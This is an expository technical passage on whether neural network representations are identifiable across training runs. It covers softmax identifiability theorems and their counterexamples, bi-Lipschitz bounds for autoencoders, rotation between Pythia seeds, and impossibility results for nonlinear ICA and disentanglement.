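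Their first test was a simulation that met all the theorem's assumptions. They drew points in the plane from a normal distribution and divided them into 18 classes by direction from the centre. They then trained a network on these classes and used its predictions as the new labels, so that other networks of the same design could represent the labelling exactly. Two networks with two-coordinate representations, trained from different random starting weights, reached the maximum average correlation after about 4,000 steps.

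The second test used contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10. Networks with 64-coordinate representations had to match a patch from the top half of an image to the correct patch from the bottom half. Linear similarity rose with more training, more data and more hidden units. Roeder and colleagues varied the number of hidden units from 64 to 8,192 and trained five pairs of models for each setting.

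Finally, they ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2. Before comparing layers, they used PCA to remove directions with little variation, since noise in those directions can produce high correlations by chance. The last hidden layers correlated much more strongly across models than three earlier layers did. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the models differ in size as well as seed, and we wouldn't expect their probabilities to be equal.

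### Nearly equal probabilities, unrelated representations

The theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, which no two trained models give. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities don't imply a nearly linear relation, at least when closeness is measured by KL divergence. Their proof builds pairs of models. In a simplified version with two coordinates and four labels, each label's output vector has length ρ and points in the direction given in the table. Each image's representation has length 1 and points in the same direction as the output vector of its correct label.

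| Label | Direction in run 1 | Direction in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| ship | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| truck | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Run 2 matches run 1 except that "ship" and "truck" are swapped, so cats are opposite ships in run 1 and opposite trucks in run 2. Linear maps send opposite points to opposite points, so no linear map turns one representation into the other.

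Suppose ρ grows while the representations stay fixed. With ρ = 3, both runs give the correct label a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. With ρ = 9, the probability is 0.9998 and the divergence is 0.001. A large enough ρ brings the divergence as close to zero as we like, but the representations get no closer to being linearly related.

This doesn't contradict Roeder and colleagues' theorem, because the runs still disagree about unlikely labels. For an image of a cat with ρ = 9, run 1 makes "truck" about 8,100 times as likely as "ship", and run 2 does the reverse. All four probabilities are below 0.0002. The KL divergence weights each difference in log-probability by the probability itself, so these differences add little to it. But the linear relation comes from the log-odds of all the labels used in the proof, however unlikely they are.

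Nielsen and colleagues also measured the effect in simulated models. They spaced the output vectors evenly around a circle, placed the representations near them, and built a second model by permuting the labels along with their representations.

| Length of output vectors (ρ) | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
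| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence falls almost ten-thousandfold, while the representations remain linearly unrelated throughout.

A corollary shows that if every input has only one correct label, the cross-entropy of both models approaches zero as ρ grows. Two training runs can therefore both be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have representations far from any linear relation. No model of this kind reaches the lowest loss, because softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly 1. The definition of statistical identifiability then holds only because there are no minimisers to compare. The problem is less extreme for text, since several tokens can often come next. But Nielsen and colleagues note that usually only a few are plausible, so two models could disagree on thousands of unlikely tokens with almost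 no effect on the loss.

### Does this happen in practice?

These models are artificial, and training might never produce anything like them. To test whether it does, Nielsen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from ten seeds, with the final layer reduced to two coordinates. In each run, images of the same class formed a cluster, and the clusters were arranged around the centre like the numbers on a clock.

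In all ten runs, automobiles were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs. Other neighbours varied between runs. Aeroplanes were next to birds in five runs, but frogs came between them in four. In one pair of runs that the paper examines closely, trucks lay between automobiles and ships in the first run and between automobiles and horses in the second. These two runs had nearly the same loss on test images, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55.

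This is good evidence that equally successful runs can have different representations. It is weaker evidence for the theorem about KL divergence, because the two models' probabilities were not nearly equal. The divergence between them was about 1.1, more than in any row of the table above. The one-coordinate example with three labels may be a better comparison, since ten classes around a circle also have many possible orders, and several may be about equally good. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that training keeps similar classes together because separating them would hurt performance, but can place the others in several equally good ways. In a layer with hundreds of coordinates, a class can have more than two neighbours, so this source of disagreement might matter less.

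### A distance that does guarantee similarity

Nielsen and colleagues' positive result replaces the KL divergence with a distance that doesn't ignore unlikely labels. For each label $y$, let $\psi(y)$ be the standard deviation, across inputs, of its log-odds against the reference. The main ingredient of the distance is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}$$

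This term is zero if the two models' rescaled log-probabilities differ by the same amount for every input. The distance combines the largest value over the labels with similar terms for the reference label and for comparisons across inputs. A label with probability one in a million counts as much as any other. For the simulated models in the table, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

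They then prove that if the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2D\varepsilon$. The dissimilarity is a score from 0 to 1, based on how strongly the two representations vary together after every coordinate is rescaled to variance 1. In simulations with two coordinates, they added noise to one model's representations until the distance reached 0.25, and the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1, well within the bound.

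The guarantee is hard to use, though. Since the dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below $1/(2D)$. This threshold is 0.25 for two coordinates and about 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 runs had a distance of about 1.55, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight and that it currently requires diversity to hold for a set containing all but one of the labels.

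The theorem also measures dissimilarity after multiplying each representation by its own displaced output vectors. These products are the log-odds, so the theorem shows that models with similar log-probabilities have similar log-odds. Recovering the representation requires multiplying by the inverse of $G^\top$, which can turn a small difference into a large one if the displaced output vectors are nearly linearly dependent.

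In a last experiment, they tested whether wider networks learn more similar representations across runs. The inputs were again points in the plane, and each class was a slice of the circle together with the slice opposite it. They trained networks with three layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units and a two-dimensional representation, using 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes and twenty seeds for each combination of width and class count. They kept only models with an accuracy above 90%. With six classes, this left 16 of the narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest.

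As the networks got wider, the average distance between their distributions fell, the distance varied less from pair to pair, and the representations became more similar. Roeder and colleagues found the same when they added hidden units. Neither identifiability theorem predicts this trend, because the representation had two coordinates at every width and the unrelated solutions still exist for wide networks. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that larger networks are biased towards similar solutions.

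## Do autoencoders and earlier layers also agree across runs?

Two runs of an autoencoder should agree up to a rigid motion if the decoder nearly preserves distances. Nelson and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect and extended it to the earlier layers of classifiers and language models. However, the theorem's error bound is too loose to guarantee anything about a real network, and the extension to language models has a gap. The experiments show partial agreement between runs.

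The softmax theorem doesn't cover autoencoders or earlier layers. It applies only to representations whose weighted sums give the log-odds directly, but an autoencoder's representation usually passes through several nonlinear layers before the output.

### The linear autoencoder

In the simplest autoencoder, the encoder multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $E$ to get $D$ coordinates, and the decoder multiplies these by a matrix $W$. The reconstruction is $WEx$. If the data have mean zero and the loss is squared error, the best reconstruction keeps only the part of $x$ along the $D$ directions of greatest variance, which are the directions PCA finds. These directions span a unique subspace unless the $D$th and $(D+1)$th principal directions have equal variance. When the subspace is unique, all runs that reach the minimum give the same reconstruction of each input.

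The reconstruction loss does not determine the coordinates within the subspace. Because there is no nonlinearity between the two layers, replacing $E$ by $VE$ and $W$ by $WV^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $V$, leaves every reconstruction the same. Any two minimisers are related in this way, so the linear autoencoder is statistically identifiable up to invertible linear maps, with ε = 0.

### What training selects

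Training may still favour some choices of $V$ over others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, worked out which ones. The idea is easiest to see with a single input number and a single coordinate, where the reconstruction is $wex$ and any weights with $we = 1$ are optimal. Suppose we train by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. At each moment, $e$ changes in proportion to $w$, and $w$ changes in proportion to $e$. As a result, $e^2$ and $w^2$ always grow or shrink by the same amount, and $c = e^2 - w^2$ keeps its starting value. Combining this with $we = 1$ gives

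$$e^2 = \frac{c + \sqrt{c^2 + 4}}{2}$$

A run that starts at $e = 1.5$ and $w = 0.5$ has $c = 2$ and ends with $e \approx 1.55$. A run that starts at $e = 0.5$ and $w = 1.5$ has $c = -2$ and ends with $e \approx 0.64$. Both reconstruct the data perfectly, but the first run's representation is 2.4 times as large as the second's.

With $D$ coordinates, the same formula applies to the eigenvalues of $EE^\top - W^\top W$. The starting weights then stretch some directions more than others, so two runs differ in which inputs they place far apart, as well as in overall scale. Shi and colleagues prove that this difference occurs with probability 1 and that more data doesn't remove it.

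Weight decay, a common technique that penalises the sum of the squared weights, does remove it. Among weights with the same product $we$, the penalty is smallest when $e$ and $w$ are equal in size, so the starting imbalance no longer matters. Shi and colleagues prove that with weight decay all minimisers have the same distances between representations, so their representations can differ only by a rigid motion. Forcing the decoder to be the transpose of the encoder ($W = E^\top$) has the same effect. Very small starting weights nearly remove it, because $c$ is then near zero.

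They tested this on linear autoencoders trained on 256 or more examples. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances to within the chosen tolerance at any sample size, and none of 500 pairs trained directly on the expected loss did either. With weight decay, tied weights or small starting weights, the runs agreed reliably once there were at least 4,096 training examples.

Real networks followed the theory less closely. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a much larger dataset resembling CIFAR-10, and compared the nine-coordinate layer just before the output across runs. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on relative distances, as predicted. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs also agreed on which images were nearest neighbours, although the researchers had predicted that they would often disagree. Small starting weights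 worked less well than expected. One reason is that these networks trained with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, changing the imbalance that gradient flow would preserve.

### Nonlinear decoders

A nonlinear decoder can undo nonlinear transformations of the representation as well as linear ones. In the white-squares example, one run could represent a square's position and another the cube of its position, as long as the second run's decoder takes the cube root. Without some limit on the decoder, we can't expect runs to agree up to any simple group of transformations.

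Nelson and colleagues limit how much the decoder can stretch or shrink distances. Let $f$ be the encoder and $g$ the decoder, meaning everything in the network after the representation. The decoder is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant $1+L$ if, for any two representations $z$ and $z'$ that are close enough together,

$$\frac{1}{1+L}\,\|z - z'\| \;\le\; \|g(z) - g(z')\| \;\le\; (1+L)\,\|z - z'\|$$

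If $L = 0$, every small step in the representation produces an equally long step in the output. Larger distances may still change, just as rolling up a sheet of paper brings opposite edges close together without stretching it.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a model whose minimisers all give the same output for each input. If every decoder has a constant of at most $1+L$, the representation is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to rigid motions, with

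$$\varepsilon = c_D\,\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta$$

Here Δ is the latent diameter (the largest distance between any two representations), and $c_D$ is a constant that depends only on the number of coordinates.

The proof begins by stitching the two representations together. Let $f'$ and $g'$ be the encoder and decoder of another run. Since the outputs are equal, $g(f(x)) = g'(f'(x))$. If $g'$ never sends two representations to the same output, we can run it backwards and get

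$$f'(x) = T(f(x)), \qquad T = g'^{-1} \circ g$$

The map $T$ translates one run's representation into the other's. The first decoder stretches a small step by a factor of at most $1+L$, and inverting the second decoder stretches it by at most another $1+L$, so $T$ stretches small steps by at most $(1+L)^2 = 1 + 2L + L^2$. The same bound holds for points far apart, because we can divide the straight line between them into small steps and add up the stretched lengths. Applying the same argument to the inverse of $T$ limits how much $T$ can shrink distances. $T$ therefore changes no distance by more than $(2L + L^2)\Delta$, which makes it a near-isometry.

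The last step uses a theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä (2001). If a map changes no distance by more than $s\Delta$, some isometry (a distance-preserving map) differs from it by at most $c_D\sqrt{s}\,\Delta$ at every point. The isometries of Euclidean space are the rigid motions. Setting $s = 2L + L^2$ gives the bound.

The square root appears because bending hardly changes distances. If we hold the ends of an elastic rod one metre long and push its middle 10 cm sideways, each half gets only about 1 cm longer. A displacement of 10% of the rod's length can therefore change distances by only about 1% of that length.

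### What the theorem assumes

The outputs must be the same in every run. With squared error, the best possible output is the average of all targets compatible with the input, which is unique. A masked autoencoder, which sees part of an image and fills in the rest, therefore has a unique best output if it is flexible enough to produce it. An ordinary autoencoder's best possible output is a perfect copy of the input, but an autoencoder with a narrow representation often can't produce one, and the best output it can produce may not be unique. For example, if the data form a round cloud in the plane and a linear autoencoder has only one coordinate, all directions for that coordinate are equally good, so different runs can reconstruct the same point differently.

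The decoder must also be smooth and injective, meaning that different representations give different outputs. This is a strong requirement for a classifier. If an early layer stores the background of a photo and later layers discard it, the rest of the network isn't injective, and the next run could store the background differently. Like the definition of statistical identifiability, the theorem applies only to global minimisers.

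### How tight is the bound?

For three coordinates, Nelson and colleagues give $c_3 \approx 18.8$. The table shows what the bound then amounts to.

| Largest distortion by the decoder ($L$) | Bound on the error, in latent diameters |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 |
| 0.0014 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 |

The bound is below one diameter only if the decoder preserves the length of every small step to within about 0.14%. At 1%, the bound is 2.7 diameters, which rules out nothing. If any two representations have the same diameter and one is shifted so that a single image has the same position in both, every other image is within two diameters of its counterpart, even if the representations are unrelated.

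More coordinates don't help, because $c_D$ never decreases as $D$ grows. It is about 2.5 in one dimension. Nelson and colleagues don't give its value for the hundreds of coordinates in a typical network, but it must be at least 18.8.

They acknowledge that $L$ is hard to measure in practice. They argue that it may be small because weight decay, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and some kinds of normalisation all push networks towards preserving lengths. This tendency is plausible, but nobody would expect networks to preserve lengths to within 0.14% at every point. The theorem is more useful as a qualitative prediction that runs should agree better when their decoders distort distances less. The true error may also be far below the bound, which has to cover the worst map that the assumptions allow.

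### Clusters and text

Going from small distances to large ones requires a further assumption that the set of representations is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two representations also represents a possible input. A filled disc is convex, unlike a pair of separate discs.

Data with distinct classes could easily violate this. Suppose an autoencoder with two coordinates puts photos of cats in one round cluster and photos of ships in another, with a gap between them. A second run does the same but rotates the ship cluster 180 degrees about its own centre, and its decoder compensates. Both decoders can preserve all small distances exactly, so $L = 0$ on the clusters. Yet any single rigid motion from one run to the other will misplace some photo by at least the radius of a cluster. Nielsen and colleagues' classifiers had a similar freedom, and arranged the classes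 around the centre in different orders.

The conditions fit text even less well. There are only finitely many texts of a given maximum length, so their representations are isolated points, and no set of two or more isolated points is convex. The condition on the decoder also becomes trivial, because each representation has a neighbourhood that contains no other.

One could repair the proof without assuming convexity by requiring the decoder to preserve the distances between all pairs of representations, near or far. But this condition is much stronger, and it excludes decoders that roll up the latent space like the sheet of paper.

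### The step to language models

For the earlier layers of language models and classifiers, Nelson and colleagues treat the final hidden layer as the output and the layers leading up to it as the decoder. They use the softmax theorem to argue that these outputs agree. But that theorem only shows that final layers agree up to an invertible linear map, while the proof of Theorem 1 requires exactly equal outputs.

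The difference matters even in the trivial case where the last block of the network passes its input on unchanged, so that the earlier and final layers are identical. The decoder then preserves distances perfectly, and Theorem 1 would imply that the earlier layers of two runs agree exactly up to a rigid motion. But the final layers of two runs can differ by a map that isn't a rigid motion, such as the one in the example with cats, dogs and ships, which stretches some distances by a factor of 2.3 and shrinks others to 0.87 of their length. The earlier layers then differ by the same map.

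There are at least two ways around this. One is to treat the log-odds as the output, since runs with equal probabilities have exactly equal log-odds. The decoder then includes the output vectors, which must also preserve distances. The other is to accept the weaker conclusion that the earlier layers of two runs agree up to a linear map, with an error that grows with how much the map between the final layers stretches. This holds if the earlier layer has as many coordinates as the final one, because a decoder that nearly preserves distances is then close to a rigid motion.

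In transformers, the usual design for language models, attention layers combine information from different tokens, so the final vector for one token depends on the earlier-layer vectors of all the tokens before it. The proof therefore applies only if the "representation" is the whole list of vectors for a text. This multiplies the number of coordinates, and with it the dimension in which the constant $c_D$ has to hold.

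### From rotations to coordinates

Even perfect agreement up to a rigid motion leaves individual coordinates without a fixed meaning. Theorem 2 of Nelson and colleagues deals with this by applying whitening and then ICA to each run's representation separately. If the original representations agree up to a linear map with an error of at most ε, the new ones agree up to a signed permutation with an error of at most

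$$\varepsilon' = K\varepsilon + K'\varepsilon^2$$

where $K$ and $K'$ don't depend on ε.

As with the sheared square, whitening leaves only a rotation unknown. ICA scores each rotation by how much the distributions of the resulting coordinates differ from a bell curve, and chooses the rotation with the highest score. The proof treats one run's representation as a slightly disturbed copy of the other's. If the score has a sharp peak, a small disturbance moves the peak only slightly, so ICA finds nearly the same coordinates in both runs.

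However, the constants can be very large. Whitening divides by the standard deviation in each direction, so it magnifies errors in directions where the representation barely varies. Suppose all representations lie within a distance of 1 from their mean and the smallest variance in any direction is 0.01. The proof's bound then allows whitening to magnify an error by a factor of 1,010, even when there is no linear map to undo. An error of 0.001 could therefore become as large as the standard deviation of a whitened coordinate. The constants also grow without limit as the peak in the ICA score gets flatter, and for a Gaussian representation there is no peak.

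Theorem 2 doesn't require the coordinates to be truly independent, or to correspond to anything in the world. It does assume that the ICA score has a single best solution, apart from order and sign. (With further assumptions about how the data arose, Nelson and colleagues extend the result to the ground-truth factors in a third theorem.)

### A test on handwritten digits

Nelson and colleagues tested whether less distortion brings more agreement by training pairs of autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The representation had two coordinates. All the weight matrices were orthogonal, so they preserved lengths, and any distortion had to come from the nonlinearity, a leaky ReLU. It multiplies negative numbers by a fixed leak α and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

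With three such steps in the decoder, the bi-Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\alpha^3$. This limit is 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5. An α of 0 gives the ordinary ReLU, for which the constant has no upper limit, and an α of 1 makes the whole network linear. They used six values of α with ten seeds for each, giving 60 pairs, then removed 11 pairs in which at least one autoencoder reconstructed the digits badly.

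As predicted, the average error after alignment by the best rigid motion fell towards zero as the measured distortion fell, even though the reconstructions were imperfect. Reconstruction was worse when the decoder preserved distances better, so the most repeatable autoencoders didn't reconstruct their inputs most accurately.

The researchers also fitted the curve $a\sqrt{L + L^2} + b$ to the errors. The theorem has $2L$ in place of $L$ and no added constant $b$. Replacing $2L$ with $L$ makes little difference to the shape, but because $a$ and $b$ are both free, the fit can't test the size of the theorem's error bound. The main plot uses the average distortion over sampled points, whereas the theorem requires the largest. A second plot using the largest value among 1,000 points looked similar.

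A more serious difficulty is that α controls the network's linearity as well as its distortion. As α approaches 1, the network becomes linear, and a linear autoencoder with orthogonal weights recovers the PCA subspace up to a rotation or reflection. Agreement at that end of the scale therefore follows from linear algebra. Some of the trend may occur because nearly linear networks have fewer distinct solutions.

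Digits form natural clusters, and the runs might also have placed these clusters differently. To check this, Nelson and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each digit, 180 pairs in all, and removed 5. The pattern was much the same, which suggests that cluster placement wasn't an important source of disagreement here.

### Published models

Nelson and colleagues also compared four pairs of existing models: two masked autoencoders labelled "timm" and "original", two masked autoencoders of different sizes named after CheXpert (a collection of chest X-rays), two seeds of the language model Pythia-160M, and two ResNet-18 image classifiers. The table gives the average distance between matching representations after the best transformation of each kind, as a fraction of the latent diameter.

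| Pair | Signed permutation | ICA, then signed permutation | Rigid motion | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two seeds | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, timm and original | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| CheXpert masked autoencoders, small and base | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The rigid motions included one overall change of scale, which Theorem 1 doesn't allow. ICA closed between 25% (Pythia) and 59% (timm and original) of the gap between the signed permutation and the rigid motion. So ICA finds some of the same axes in both models, but far from all of them.

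Nelson and colleagues see the results as confirming the theory, with linear agreement for Pythia and rigid agreement for the masked autoencoders. The numbers don't fit that description well. Replacing a rigid motion with a linear map reduces Pythia's error by only 13%, but reduces the masked autoencoders' error by 67% and 54%. If rigid motions captured most of the difference between two masked autoencoders, a linear map should have little left to correct.

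Some of that improvement may be due to overfitting. The errors were computed on data that the models had seen in training. A linear map has about twice as many adjustable parameters as a rigid motion, and it can never do worse on the examples used to fit it. A comparison on held-out examples would show how much of the improvement is real.

It is also hard to say whether an error of 0.131 is small, because the table has no baseline for unrelated models. If most representations were at a distance of about 1 from their average, and the two most extreme were 10 apart, guessing the average for every input would give an error of only about 0.1.

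The table provides little evidence about earlier layers. The Pythia and ResNet rows compare final hidden layers, where the relevant result is the softmax theorem, and ResNet-18 may have too few classes for even that theorem to apply. The masked autoencoders do have nonlinear decoders, but the researchers compared the average of each image's patch vectors, while the decoder receives each patch's vector separately.

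### Inner layers of language models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) provides better evidence on earlier layers. It compares the inner layers of nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds, using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's vectors from a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector.

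A sparse autoencoder trained on one model usually failed completely on another. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post on the same finding, reports mean scores across seeds of −2.11 to 0.75, with negative scores in every inner layer from the second block onwards. McCann used one batch of text to find the rotation that best matched the two models' vectors. After this rotation, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99, within 0.025 of the autoencoder's scores on the model it was trained on.

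The rotations looked as if they were drawn uniformly at random, so the individual coordinates of two runs were essentially unrelated. This roughly matches the very weak alignment between neurons that de Varda and colleagues measured in a larger Pythia model.

McCann found the same pattern in a small two-layer transformer trained to track nested brackets, even when the runs shared the same frozen input and output weights. Rotations may be so common because the model's layers rescale each vector according to its length before using it. Rotating all the vectors preserves their lengths, so the weights can compensate exactly, but stretching them changes their lengths in a way the weights can't fully undo. The linear autoencoder has no rescaling step, so its weights can compensate for any invertible map.

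These results agree with the conclusion of Theorem 1, though McCann didn't measure how far the later layers distort distances. The reconstruction score is also an indirect measure of agreement. In a control in *Features of SAEs are universal*, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors was enough to score 0.94 to 0.98. A high score after rotation therefore shows that the two clouds of vectors have nearly the same shape, which they wouldn't if one were a stretched version of the other. It doesn't show that each text has the same place in both clouds, which statistical identifiability requires.

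## Why can data alone not reveal the factors that generated it?

Data alone can't reveal the factors that generated it because different factors, combined in different ways, can produce the same data. More examples don't help, since all of these possible explanations fit even the complete data distribution equally well. Choosing between them requires assumptions about how the data arose, and how strong those assumptions must be depends largely on whether the factors mix linearly.

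### Linear mixtures

Rotating independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1 leaves their joint distribution unchanged, which is why ICA couldn't recover such factors in the earlier example. If the data are $x = Au$, where $A$ is the mixing matrix and $u$ contains the factors, and $v = Ru$ is a rotated copy of $u$, then $x = (AR^{-1})v$ as well. The same data are therefore a linear mixture of either $u$ or $v$, and both sets of factors are independent and Gaussian.

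Counting constraints and unknowns leads to the same conclusion. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, the means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution. Ten observed variables have 55 distinct variances and covariances, but a ten-by-ten mixing matrix has 100 unknown entries. The difference, 45, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

Non-Gaussian factors don't have this problem. Whitening leaves only a rotation undetermined, so it is enough to ask whether a rotated pair of factors could also be independent. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the logarithms of the two factors' densities, and assume these are smooth. If the coordinates $v_1$ and $v_2$ after a rotation by φ are independent, their joint log-density is a function of $v_1$ plus a function of $v_2$. Its derivative with respect to both must then be zero, which works out as

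$$\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi\,\big[q_2''(u_2) - q_1''(u_1)\big] = 0$$

Unless φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, $q_1''(u_1)$ must equal $q_2''(u_2)$ for all $u_1$ and $u_2$. Since the two factors vary separately, both second derivatives must be constant. Only a Gaussian has a log-density with a constant second derivative, so the rotation is ambiguous only if both factors are Gaussian. With more factors, at most one may be Gaussian if ambiguous rotations are to be ruled out. Darmois and Skitovich proved the underlying result in the 1950s, and *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) made it widely known.

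Some of the other assumptions can be weaker than in the classical theory. Forré proves that the factors remain identifiable under added Gaussian noise if no factor contains an independent Gaussian part and the mixing matrix loses no information. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that, except in special cases, independence can be relaxed to the condition that knowing one factor doesn't change the expected value of any other. The assumption that the mixing is linear is much harder to give up.

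### Three programs that draw the same squares

Suppose the white squares lie in a frame of width 1, and all possible pairs of a left edge $\ell$ and a right edge $r$ are equally common. The pairs then fill the triangle $0 < \ell < r < 1$ evenly. The two edges aren't independent, because the left one can't lie beyond the right one.

A construction by Darmois turns them into independent coordinates. For any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, it computes

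$$z_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad z_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

The second formula is the conditional cumulative distribution function. If $x_1$ is the position of the right edge and $x_2$ the position of the left, $z_1$ is the share of all images whose right edge is no further along than this image's. Among images with the same right edge, $z_2$ is the share whose left edge is no further along than this image's.

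The right edge is at most $r$ in a fraction $r^2$ of the triangle, so $z_1 = r^2$. Given $r$, the left edge is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $r$, so $z_2 = \ell/r$. Both coordinates are uniform between 0 and 1, and they are independent because $z_2$ has the same distribution for every $r$.

Starting from the left edge gives a different pair of independent coordinates, $1-(1-\ell)^2$ and $(r-\ell)/(1-\ell)$. Starting from the width of the square, $w = r - \ell$, gives another pair, $1-(1-w)^2$ and $\ell/(1-w)$.

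Each pair corresponds to a program that draws a square. The program that chooses the right edge first picks two independent random numbers between 0 and 1. It puts the right edge at the square root of the first number, then multiplies that position by the second number to get the left edge. Of the other two programs, one starts with the left edge and the other with the width. All three produce exactly the same distribution of images but use different factors, as two example images show.

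| Program | Factors for edges at 0.1 and 0.4 | Factors for edges at 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right edge first | 0.16, 0.25 | 0.64, 0.25 |
| Left edge first | 0.19, 0.33 | 0.36, 0.75 |
| Width first | 0.51, 0.14 | 0.84, 0.50 |

Going from one image to the other changes only one factor of the right-edge program but both factors of each of the others. The programs' factors therefore differ by more than their order, signs or scales, and we can't tell from any number of images which program drew them. Preferring simple explanations wouldn't help us choose between the left-edge and right-edge programs either, since they mirror each other and are equally simple.

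Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be anything. Their version of the construction handles any number of variables. It adds one coordinate at a time, each independent of those before it, much as the Gram–Schmidt method makes vectors perpendicular one by one. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as one of the true factors if independence were the only criterion.

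Requiring non-Gaussian factors doesn't help, because one can stretch each coordinate separately to give it any continuous distribution. Finding independent coordinates also doesn't show that the true factors were independent. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction produces independent coordinates even from dependent factors.

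However, all runs return $r^2$ and $\ell/r$ if every run has to start from the right edge and each coordinate has to increase with the edge it describes. Xi's (2022) thesis *Indeterminacy in Latent Variable Models* proved that a class of models with this kind of fixed order leaves no ambiguity, so different users would get the same values from enough data. But those values are the true factors only if the right-edge program drew the squares.

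### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors $u$ with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps $f$ leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but mix them completely, so that changing any one factor changes every coordinate of $f(u)$.

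The proof reduces the general case to the Gaussian one. It converts each factor separately into a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable, rotates the result so that every new coordinate depends on every old one, and converts back. The table shows these steps for two images whose factors are uniform between 0 and 1, using a rotation of 45 degrees.

| Step | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90 |
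| Convert to bell curves | 0, 1.28 | 1.28, 1.28 |
| Rotate | −0.91, 0.91 | 0, 1.81 |
| Convert back | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.50, 0.97 |

The images differ in only one true factor but in both new factors. Over the whole distribution, the new factors are still independent and uniform.

Suppose an encoder recovers the true factors $u$ perfectly. The same data could have come from a process with factors $f(u)$, whose mixing function inverts $f$ and then applies the original mixing function. The encoder receives the same images in both cases and gives the same outputs, so it must be wrong about at least one of the processes. This holds for every method that learns from the images alone, however good its training.

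Data alone can't reveal the factors even up to a linear map. If the factors follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, rotating each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre leaves the distribution unchanged, and no linear map can undo that change.

Locatello and colleagues say the result may not surprise readers who know ICA, and Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. The theorem covers only independent factors, but Gresele and colleagues note that assuming another fixed distribution for the factors wouldn't be enough either.

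### What 12,000 models showed

The same paper tested the leading methods of the time, all variants of the variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder's encoder gives a mean and a spread for each coordinate instead of a single number, and the loss pulls the coordinates towards independent standard normal distributions. The variants push the coordinates harder towards independence, by an adjustable amount.

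Locatello and colleagues trained six methods at six strengths each on seven image datasets with known factors, using 50 seeds for every combination. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, on six measures of disentanglement.

On average, method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. A run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. These shares depend partly on the study's design, since testing a wider range of strengths would probably have increased the share explained by strength.

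The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the factors. Reconstruction error and similar quantities showed no clear relation to the scores. When settings that had scored well were reused with a new seed on the same dataset and measure, they did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9% when the measure changed too, which is not far above chance.

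The spread in scores across seeds is also evidence about whether runs agree. The measures ignore the order and signs of the coordinates, so two runs whose representations match up to a signed permutation should get nearly the same score. Many pairs didn't, so their representations differed by more than a signed permutation. They might still have matched up to a rigid motion, because rotating a representation can change its score. Equal scores wouldn't have shown agreement, since two runs can mix the factors equally badly in different ways.

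The theorem doesn't predict this spread, since all 50 seeds could have learned the same wrong factors, as PCA does. Part of the explanation may be that variational autoencoders are trained toward Gaussian coordinates. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that this brings back the rotation problem from the linear case.

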